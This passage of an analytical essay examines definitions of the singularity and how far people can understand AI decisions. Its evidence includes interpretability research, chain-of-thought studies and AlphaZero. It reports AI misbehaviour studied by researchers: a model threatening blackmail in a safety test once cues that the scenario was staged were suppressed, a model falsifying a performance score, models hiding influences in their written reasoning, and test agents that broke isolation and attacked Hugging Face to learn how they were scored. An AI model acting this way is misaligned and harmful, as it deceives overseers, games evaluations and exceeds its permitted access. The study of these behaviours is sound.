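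His main example of unexplainability is a neural network that approves or rejects a loan using a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all hundred with the network's weights would be useless to the applicant. Naming only the two most important would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

That "might" is important because the other 98 facts may or may not be able to change the decision. Suppose the system adds up points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero, and the two main facts contribute −9. If the other 98 could never add more than 5 points between them, the short explanation is exact, since everyone with those two facts gets refused. If they could add 12, Yampolskiy is right and the short explanation will be wrong for some applicants. Real networks don't simply add up points, but some of their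 decisions also have a short, fully accurate explanation and others don't.

He also offers a more general argument from data compression:

1. A useful explanation must be simpler than the full model but keep all the information relevant to the decision.
2. Explaining is therefore a form of lossless compression.
3. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all and keep them distinct. For example, there are eight strings of three digits and only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string.
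4. Some decisions therefore can't be compressed into an explanation.

Step 3 is sound, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. The counting shows that some strings are incompressible, but it doesn't show that any AI system's decisions correspond to those strings. Typical incompressible strings look random, whereas a network is useful because it has picked up regularities in its data. Yampolskiy also quotes work by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado that treats being hard to comprehend and being hard to compress as different properties. If they are different, a theorem about compression can't settle whether people can comprehend an AI system's decisions.

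Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could restrict itself to decisions it knows how to explain. He rejects this because those decisions would not be the best available, which might be unsafe. This is a reason to think that requiring explanations would lead to worse decisions, which is a weaker conclusion than that explanations are impossible.

He changes what counts as an explanation when he argues for incomprehensibility. He writes that an explanation is ideally a proof that the decision was correct, as when a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing a forced checkmate in twelve moves. Proofs can be arbitrarily long, so some will be too long for anyone to follow. But this kind of proof shows that the move is good, not how the program found it, so his argument is now about verifying decisions rather than explaining them. The chess example also contradicts his conclusion that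 a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable, because a strong player could follow all twelve moves.

Yampolskiy uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in the same way. By that theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. Yampolskiy concedes that the translation might not preserve the meaning of the decision. The theorem also doesn't rule out explaining how a system reached its answer, because any finished computation is a finite list of steps, and that list proves that the program gave the output it did.

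The rest of his argument is about the gap in ability. He expects a barrier to understanding any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because no one has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, only about one person in 10^23 would score 250 or higher, so nobody would reach it however easy the concepts were. He also compares the seven or so items people hold in short-term memory with the trillion a machine might hold, but people have dealt with that limit for thousands of years by writing things down. He accepts that, with infinite time, people would be in the same theoretical class of computer as a superintelligence, so the barrier he describes is one of time and resources.

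Yampolskiy also cites as support a theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, who wanted to know whether people could understand software with full human-level intelligence if it existed. Charlesworth says his Comprehensibility Theorem implies that no agent, human or artificial, can comprehend itself in a "rigorous and deductive" sense, and that this holds even for agents that make mistakes. Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself.

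The inference is not justified, because a person can correctly say "I took an umbrella because the forecast was for rain" without a complete theory of their own mind. The theorem is also about an agent understanding itself, whereas the singularity definition is about people understanding machines. Nor does the theorem settle how much people could understand about machines by experiment instead of deduction. And if the theorem is right, no one has ever had the kind of understanding it rules out, so it can't be used to date when people lost it.

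Requiring 100% accuracy causes the same problem for explanations of other things. A completely accurate explanation of why a storm hit a town would have to include the state of the air across much of the planet, but meteorologists can explain storms well enough for most purposes. Human decisions can't be explained with complete accuracy either. Yampolskiy calls people "black boxes" who can't explain how they recognise a face, and he cites experiments in which patients with surgically divided brains often made up reasons for what they had already done. He concludes that unexplainability affects all sufficiently complex intelligences. If so, a bank manager's decision to refuse a loan is as unexplainable as a neural network's, and a singularity defined this way would have started with the first human brain.

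Yampolskiy insists on the strict standard because he sees "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". This is a fair point about safety, since an explanation that is right 99% of the time may be wrong in exactly the case that causes an accident. But the standard is too strict for defining an event. A workable definition would require only an explanation good enough to predict how the decision changes when the facts change. Whether people have such an explanation would then be an open question for each system.

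### Whether the event is already in the past

The most damaging objection to definitions based on understanding is that they seem to apply to decades-old technology. Trippi and Turban published a book on neural networks in finance in 1992, and Walczak and Sincich tested them for university admissions in 1999. Those networks were tiny by modern standards, but their users could not tell from the weights why a network had made a decision. If opacity is enough, the singularity had already happened, unnoticed, by 1999.

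A defender can reply that people merely hadn't understood those systems, and that only decisions no human could understand should count. Changing "opaque" to "incomprehensible" means the definition no longer places the singularity in the past, but it also makes the event much harder to detect. Even a long record of failed attempts to explain a decision can't show that it is incomprehensible, because the next person to try might succeed.

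The length of an explanation can't normally prove that a decision is beyond human understanding. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through about seven billion words in eighty years. If the shortest exact explanation of a decision were longer than that, no individual could finish it. But there is no general method for finding the shortest description of something, so nobody could normally be sure that a shorter explanation didn't exist. A thousand readers could also divide seven billion words between them and finish in a month. Whether humanity would then have understood the decision depends again on whether one person has to understand all of it.

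The reply is still the best version of the definition, because it at least describes something new. But anyone who announces that the event has occurred is claiming that no future expert will understand the AI's decisions.

### Opacity as a design choice

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, raises a different challenge, about the cause. He agrees that current neural networks are totally incomprehensible inside ("opaque" in the table's terms), but he blames the way people build them. A network has far more adjustable numbers than it needs in theory, each artificial neuron may respond to thousands of inputs at once, and the network lacks the separate parts and levels that let engineers understand other machines piece by piece. He sees "no intrinsic reason for this limitation" and thinks a different design approach could remove it.

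Erden takes biology as his model. Evolution had no designer, but it produced bodies with repeated parts and semi-independent modules, so a bat's forelimbs could become wings while its legs stayed legs. Erden argues that AI systems should also learn in a structured way. He expects people to understand each level of a large system when they look at that level alone, not to take in the whole system at a glance. The analogy is only partly encouraging, because modular bodies are still very hard to understand after centuries of work by biologists.

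People have also faced this choice before, and they chose the designs that were harder to understand. In Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright recalls that one school of AI research relied on formal rules, and that with such a program "you understand the whole thing because you can read it". He exaggerates, given Yampolskiy's point about endless "if" statements. But that school lost to neural networks, which worked better. Erden himself attributes both the success of neural networks and their opacity to their surplus of adjustable numbers. Developers could therefore choose understandable designs, but they would probably have to give up some ability until someone shows that such designs perform as well.

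If Erden is right, a singularity defined by opacity would be reversible, and its date would depend more on what companies chose to build than on how intelligent their machines were. His argument is weaker against the stricter definition, because a system made of well-labelled parts could still reach a decision through a billion steps. Each step might be clear, but no one could understand the whole sequence.

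### A formal metric

Lara and colleagues tried to calculate the probability of the singularity instead of relying on opinions. They define it as the arrival of AGI, with consequences that are "impossible to understand and predict for humans". They list nine abilities, including learning, creativity, reasoning and initiative, and seven achievements, such as Deep Blue's chess victory, AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus. Each ability starts with a probability of 50%. They then judge how strongly each achievement supports each ability and update the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. AlphaGo raises creativity from 85% to 97%, partly because of its move 37. They average the nine final probabilities to get 83%, which they give as the probability that AGI will arrive.

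The theorem is reliable, but the inputs are the researchers' own judgements, so the result is still an opinion. All seven achievements are successes, so the figures can rise but never fall. Averaging them is also hard to justify. The figures for initiative and overcoming apparent contradictions stay at 50% because none of the achievements is relevant to them, and the figure for resolving ambiguity reaches only 60%. If AGI needed all nine abilities and they were independent, the right calculation would be to multiply the figures, which gives about 14%.

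The larger problem with using this metric for a definition based on understanding is that it measures only machines. None of the nine abilities involves a human being, so the metric would still give 83% even if Go professionals could explain every move AlphaGo ever made. A relevant metric would have to specify a type of decision, a group of experts and a time limit, and then count how often the experts fail to say what the system would have done if the facts had been different.

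## How far people can understand and check AI decisions today

Nobody has counted how often experts fail to understand AI decisions in general, but researchers have measured parts of the problem. Their results depend heavily on what they ask people to do. For example, some decisions that nobody could predict are fairly easy to explain, and people can easily check some results that almost nobody understands.

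In a recent *Science* editorial, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warn that people's understanding of AI is falling behind. 刘 (2026) summarises their three reasons in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*. AI systems increasingly design and tune other AI systems, in mathematical spaces that people can't picture. They also interact more with each other, and their communication may drift away from human language and reasoning. And they are learning so much about human behaviour that they may come to understand people better than people understand AI.

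The editorial argues that these trends exist but doesn't measure them. The second has some anecdotal support. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* reports that some agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, stopped using English, though the article concedes that most of what they wrote was closer to "AI slop" than to science. The third is hard to test because there is no common scale for the two kinds of understanding. Horvitz and West conclude that people must keep the ability to question and audit AI systems' decisions, because watching how the systems behave isn't enough.

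### Reading a model from the inside

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, and the last list gives a probability for every possible next word. Anyone who has the model can read all these numbers, but it is hard to find out what they stand for.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by Anthropic researchers to trace the whole route from a question to its answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for parts of the model out of "features", patterns of activity that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, features for Texas became active first and led to "Austin". When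 they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The method gave researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the map it produced covered only part of the computation, and people needed hours to interpret the map of a short prompt. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, so a quarter is not an estimate of the share of AI decisions that people can explain.

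A newer method looks only for ideas that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate for each layer

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

where h is the list of numbers at that layer and h_final is the list at the last one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h would change h_final, at the same point in the text or later. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts, which removes effects that are peculiar to one context. Multiplying J by the numbers at a particular moment, and converting the result into words as the model's final step does, gives a ranked list of the words that those numbers make the model more likely to say. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and the part of the model's activity that it picks out the J-space.

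Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports tests of whether the words the lens finds affect the model's answer. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" makes Claude answer 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to the correct ones for China.

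These experiments come close to the previous section's test for opacity, which was to predict what changing one internal part will do and then change it. The researchers modified one part and got the result they expected, which is hard to reconcile with Erden's claim that the inside of a neural network is totally incomprehensible and that this hinders engineers from modifying its individual parts.

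But he may still be right about much of the network. By Anthropic's estimate, the J-space makes up under 10% of the activity inside the model and never contains more than a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers deleted it, Claude could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. For other tasks, the lens misses what drives the output. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the language of a passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so some other part of the network was evidently tracking the language.

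The lens also has technical limits. In its basic form, it detects only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word), and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues believe it captures the underlying structure "only approximately and incompletely".

Even so, the lens has explained behaviour that people could not have explained from the model's output. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never blackmailed him. The lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on signs that the scenario was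 staged.

Other readings rely more on interpretation. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, the word "realistic" appeared as the model decided to edit the file. Anthropic takes this as a likely sign that the model intended to make the fake data look plausible, but a single word isn't enough to establish that without a further experiment.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic studying its own models. The company has released the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so the basic technique is not specific to Claude. But outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself without access to its internal numbers.

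### What models write about their own reasoning

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than examining its internal workings, but Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which the model's explanation was wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

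Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more promising because the text comes before the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how much this text reveals. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Accounts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

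A model can easily use a hint that gives away the answer without writing about it, though. METR repeated the experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and found that the written reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of calculations that a model can't do without it than of small influences on the model's answer.

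Both studies used models from 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The previous section suggested that a workable definition of understanding would require people to predict what a system decides when the facts change. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They tried to find chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and teach them to four grandmasters.

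They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably depend on something the program learned late in its training. They then compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a list of numbers v, as simple as possible, such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the program's internal numbers in the better and worse lines, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If one v satisfies this condition in many positions, the same idea may lie behind AlphaZero's choice in all of them. The researchers call each such v a concept.

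Fewer than two in a hundred concepts made it into the experiment. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not explain those concepts consistently better than human games did. The grandmasters therefore saw only concepts that had already proved teachable to a machine. The rejected concepts were not necessarily incomprehensible to people, since many were familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

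The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles. They then studied the program's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
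| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual values of the pieces. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and without that pawn move White would be losing. An ordinary club player can follow this explanation, although a world champion didn't find the plan. On new puzzles for this concept, the same grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

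The researchers call the result a proof of concept, and their caution is justified. Four grandmasters is a very small sample, and seeing the solutions may have primed them to look for strange moves, regardless of which concept they were taught. When the student was a program, the researchers controlled for this by also giving it lessons from randomly chosen AlphaZero positions, and the lessons based on concepts worked better. They did not make this comparison with the grandmasters.

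It is also unclear how well anyone could explain the concepts in words. The researchers say they can't tell exactly what the two positions they describe for this concept have in common for AlphaZero. The grandmasters seem to have learned to apply something that nobody can yet define, as people often do with grammar. If understanding means being able to predict decisions, they partly understood AlphaZero, since the best players in the world still missed more than half of its moves.

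### Checking proofs without understanding them

In mathematics, people can sometimes be certain that an answer is right before anyone understands it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it has not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

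Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. The check is the same regardless of how long the proof is, who wrote it or whether anyone has read it. Lean also rejects a proof with a gap unless the author marks the gap with the word "sorry", so reviewers can search for missing steps. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, Quartz reported that the files contained no "sorry".

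If a proof passes, the formal theorem is guaranteed to follow from the axioms, but it may not mean what mathematicians think it means. In Lean's standard library, for example, 1/0 equals 0 by convention, so a careless statement about 1/x could be true at x = 0 for a reason its author never intended. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Leech and colleagues report that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October release match the original ones.

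Checking the formal statement can be much easier than reading the proof. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas mathematicians could previously rule out only a narrowing part of that region. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes up nine lines and uses the library's existing definition of the function. A number theorist could check those nine lines in an afternoon and let the computer check the proof.

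Most of the release has no such shortcut. OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). OpenAI also warned that the unformalised results could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, about 2% of the manuscripts. Few people had had time to read them, so the true share with errors is probably higher.

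Errors could also spread from one manuscript to another. The model produced a 62-page argument that, if correct, settles whether one algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody has confirmed any of the three.

A Lean proof also leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a proof. It records every step but doesn't show which steps contain the new idea, or why anyone would have thought to try them. There is little other evidence of how the model found its results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems, and Leech and colleagues object to the company calling them "reasoning traces".

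Mathematicians have started to work out the ideas for themselves. The zeta manuscript, which people edited for readability, presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Within two days, the number theorist Frank Calegari published a digest describing the result as one that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a human who had done this would instantly win a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics for people under 40. These are informed first reactions to one well-checked result. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the release as a whole.

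Others object to the release whether or not the proofs are correct. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared a statement from the Association for Human Mathematics. The group asked researchers to suspend their work with OpenAI, and described publishing more than 700 files at once as a show of power rather than scholarship. It wants a science centred on human understanding. OpenAI accepts that people don't yet understand the major results, since it has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help them do so.

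### Explaining an attack afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, an attack nobody had predicted. OpenAI traced it to its agents only on 20 July, a week after it ended.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) nevertheless gives a fairly clear account of what the agents were trying to do. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Someone who saw only the attack would probably have guessed that they wanted the answers.

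"Motive" here means the goal that best fits what the agents wrote and did. METR's conclusion is rightly tentative, because the 2025 experiments show that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. A stronger test would be to run the agents again with the scoring rules explained in full and see whether they still attacked anything. But the investigation counts against the most pessimistic reading of Horvitz and West's second reason, because these agents communicated on a large scale without permission and people could still work out what they were trying to do.

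The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that recent incidents of this kind had less to do with mysterious new abilities than with flaws in oversight and engineering. That may well be correct, but weak safeguards explain only why the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, not why they did, which is what METR was trying to explain.

The investigation also took a long time. The attack lasted about three days, and METR published its report more than six weeks after the attack began. An explanation this late can help engineers prevent future incidents, but it is no use to anyone deciding whether to stop one that is still under way.

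### Which failures are present

The seven failures from the previous section are not equally common in current systems.

| Failure | Today | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast to follow | Present | A model can write proofs far faster than mathematicians can read them |
| Opaque | Partial | Researchers can identify and change some internal patterns, but can't interpret most of the activity |
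| Unpredictable | Present | Nobody foresaw the attack on Hugging Face, and world champions miss many of AlphaZero's moves |
| Unexplainable | Partial | Some decisions have short explanations that hold up when researchers change the model, but many have none so far |
| Incomprehensible | Not shown | No study here gave experts an accurate explanation that proved beyond them |
| Not verifiable | Depends on the field | Lean can check a formal proof, but nothing comparable can check METR's account of a motive |
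| Cannot be overruled | Absent in these cases | OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them |

Some AI decisions may be impossible for people to understand, even though this hasn't been shown. To test whether a decision is incomprehensible, researchers need an accurate explanation to show experts, and they don't have one for most decisions by large models. The AlphaZero study can't settle the question either, because it excluded every concept that a weaker program failed to learn.

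The mathematics release may offer a better test. A Lean proof shows exactly why a theorem is true, though not how the model found it, and the best mathematicians in each field now have hundreds of these proofs to study. If number theorists still can't explain why the zeta argument works ten years from now, even though a computer has checked every line, that would be the first serious evidence that people can verify a machine's reasoning without being able to comprehend it.

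## Whether the definitions name one event

Runaway growth, self-improving machines, failed forecasts and incomprehensible decisions might all describe one event. People once thought the morning star and the evening star were two bodies, but both are Venus. A long list of definitions therefore doesn't prove that they name several events. A real or possible case in which one definition applies and another doesn't would be better evidence.

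### Attempts to sort the meanings

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separated the weak and strong forms of Vinge's claim, and it did the same for two other ideas. He divided writers on the singularity into three schools:

- Accelerating Change (Kurzweil): technology feeds on itself, so people should expect more change in their lifetimes than the recent past suggests. In the strong form, change follows smooth curves, and people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.
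- Event Horizon (Vinge): minds better than human ones will make the future extremely strange or, in the strong form, impossible to predict.
- Intelligence Explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself): smarter minds can create minds that are smarter still. In the strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

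Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other, but that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecast that extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, a dollar would then buy about 30 quadrillion times as much computing power as in 2026. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that no one can make this forecast, because doing so would require outguessing superhuman minds. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the forecast is too slow, because research would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

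Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion conflict, though the example doesn't cover this. If we can't predict what superhuman minds will do, as Event Horizon holds, then we can't predict that they will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits, as Intelligence Explosion holds.

The strong claims can't all be true of the same future. The core claims can, but that isn't enough to show that they describe one event. A recession can make a change of government more likely, and both can happen in the same year, but they are still separate events.

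Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when writers mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste". It annoyed him even more when people who had heard of the idea third-hand took it for a religion about "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing". He also objected to definitions that came without an argument. An old Extropian FAQ defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down, and Yudkowsky asked what made that point interesting apart from its definition. That definition is also nearly the opposite of infinite growth. By that definition, the world's population had its singularity in the twentieth century, when growth peaked and von Foerster's formula was still rising toward infinity.

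In a 2010 overview of models of the singularity, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed nine meanings of the term, including both infinite progress and the point where growth starts to slow. The main groups he found were close to Yudkowsky's three schools.

After almost a decade of conferences and edited essays, the computer scientist Amnon Eden concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that "all careful expositions" of a singularity arriving by the middle of the century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

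The formula fits the founding texts badly. Eden calls Ulam's sentence von Neumann's "canonical definition" and uses it to illustrate discontinuity, but it doesn't mention superintelligence. He applies "acceleration" to many quantities, including intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output and the flow of energy through physical systems, so two writers who both predict acceleration could be describing unrelated quantities. He uses "discontinuity" for both the inability to foresee events and the inability to understand them, which can occur separately.

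Eden calls the singularity "an ambiguous term" because it can mean superintelligent machines or superintelligent people. He describes the machine version as one of the greatest threats to human existence and the human version as humanity's "most magnificent transcendence". The distinction between machines and people is sound, but it doesn't determine the outcome, since obedient machines could make life much better and a few enhanced people could make it much worse for everyone else.

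He also concludes that some singularities are "implausible, incoherent, or no singular", but gives no example of an incoherent one. His main example is the work of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the arrival of superintelligence would be more important than earlier jumps in complexity. That view is coherent, though it may be wrong. A better example of incoherence would be a singularity that combined the strong claims Yudkowsky separated, such as the claim that nothing after the singularity is predictable and the claim that people will merge with machines after it, by a stated year.

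### Cases that separate the definitions

| Definition | What would show that it had happened |
|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity | Strictly nothing, because nobody can measure an infinite quantity |
| Explosive growth | Output grows by tens of per cent a year, and the growth rate keeps rising |
| Superintelligence | An AI system is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks |
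| Self-sustaining self-improvement | AI progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or computing power from outside |
| Merger of people and AI | Computers connected to people's brains do most of their thinking |
| Prediction horizon | The reach of the best forecasts shrinks year after year |
| Loss of understanding | Experts with an accurate explanation and plenty of time still can't say how a decision would change if the facts did |
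| Loss of control | People order AI systems to stop, and the systems carry on |

A world could meet one of these tests and fail most of the others. Suppose developers stop training new models in 2030, but courts, banks and hospitals go on using the last ones for decades. Experts never understand why those models make some of their decisions. The economy grows by 1% a year, because most work still depends on people, buildings and permits, and economists forecast it about as well as they do now. People in this world no longer understand some important decisions, but no AI system is improving, and there is no explosion in intelligence or economic growth.

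AI's economic effects could plausibly lag behind its capabilities. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby says that the frontier of AI is accelerating very fast, but that companies will take a while to work out how to make it productive.

The reverse case is a self-improving AI whose work people can follow. Suppose each doubling of the software's efficiency takes ten new ideas, and an expert needs a week to understand one of them. One expert can keep up if the efficiency doubles every six months, and ten can if it doubles every week. If it doubles every day, seventy experts can still understand every idea, but only a week late, when the software is 128 times as efficient. This assumes that the ideas don't get harder to understand, which they might. But the growth equation doesn't require them to, so people could in principle understand an intelligence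 explosion from beginning to end.

A published scenario describes explosive growth without superintelligence. *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, includes a plan in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, real output in this scenario grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. Five years of doubling would make the economy 32 times as large before anyone built a superintelligence. The newsletter's view is that the economics are absurd, and that may well be right. But the scenario only has to be free of contradiction to show that the definitions can describe different events. Very large numbers of robots and AI systems of roughly human ability could multiply output as more workers and factories do.

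Superintelligence could also arrive without the other events called the singularity. A laboratory might build a superintelligent system, use it only to answer questions in pure mathematics, and bar it from work on AI. Few people expect developers to be so restrained, but that expectation is about how people will behave and doesn't follow from any definition of superintelligence.

### What people meant in 2026

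Most people who announced the singularity in 2026 did not say which of these events they meant. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) and *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) report the statements in the table, except for one that Investment Watch Blog reproduces from a post on X.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk | "we have entered the singularity" |
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" |
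| 22 July | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we are now, like, in the singularity" |
| August | Patrick and John Collison, Stripe | The world entered the singularity "as of January 1st" |
| October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | The singularity began this year |
| Late November | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Recursive self-improvement is "occurring now, this month" |

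Shivam reports that Hassabis used the phrase after Google's I/O conference, but Kahn says he used it on a Stanford podcast, so he may have said it twice.

Musk seems to mean a low threshold. Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן* quotes a longer version of his July statement, in which he says that AI is already superhuman in many fields. That is true, but chess programs were superhuman in one field by the end of the 1990s, and calculators were superhuman at arithmetic before that. Musk chose "many", which fits AI in 2026, over "one" or the "nearly all" required for superintelligence, and he gave no reason for drawing the line there.

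Altman's meaning is less clear. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which, as Shivam points out, he distinguished from an AI system "completely autonomously updating its own code". So he accepts the process definition and counts the process from its very beginning. But the essay describes a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine, and this conflicts with his claim on the podcast that "This is the moment", as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

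His 2025 remark about being "past the event horizon" is consistent with the new one, since an object falling into a black hole crosses the horizon before it reaches the singularity. But he probably used both phrases loosely.

Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, describing Kurzweil's as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. That description fits Vinge's version better. Kurzweil's curve has no break, and he has published dates for what he expects to happen along the way.

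Hassabis made the most cautious statement, comparing the present to the foothills of the singularity. He also described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. His foothills remark fits almost any definition that puts the event in the future. It would also be very hard to prove wrong, because nobody has said what would mark the end of this early stage.

Clark told the International Monetary Fund that Vinge had defined the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Vinge did expect that, but his own definition is more demanding, because it requires that the old models be discarded. Clark's definition arguably already fits mathematics, where people will need months or years to work through the proofs that OpenAI released in October. But people who can't keep up today can catch up if new results come more slowly, so a singularity in Clark's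 sense could end.

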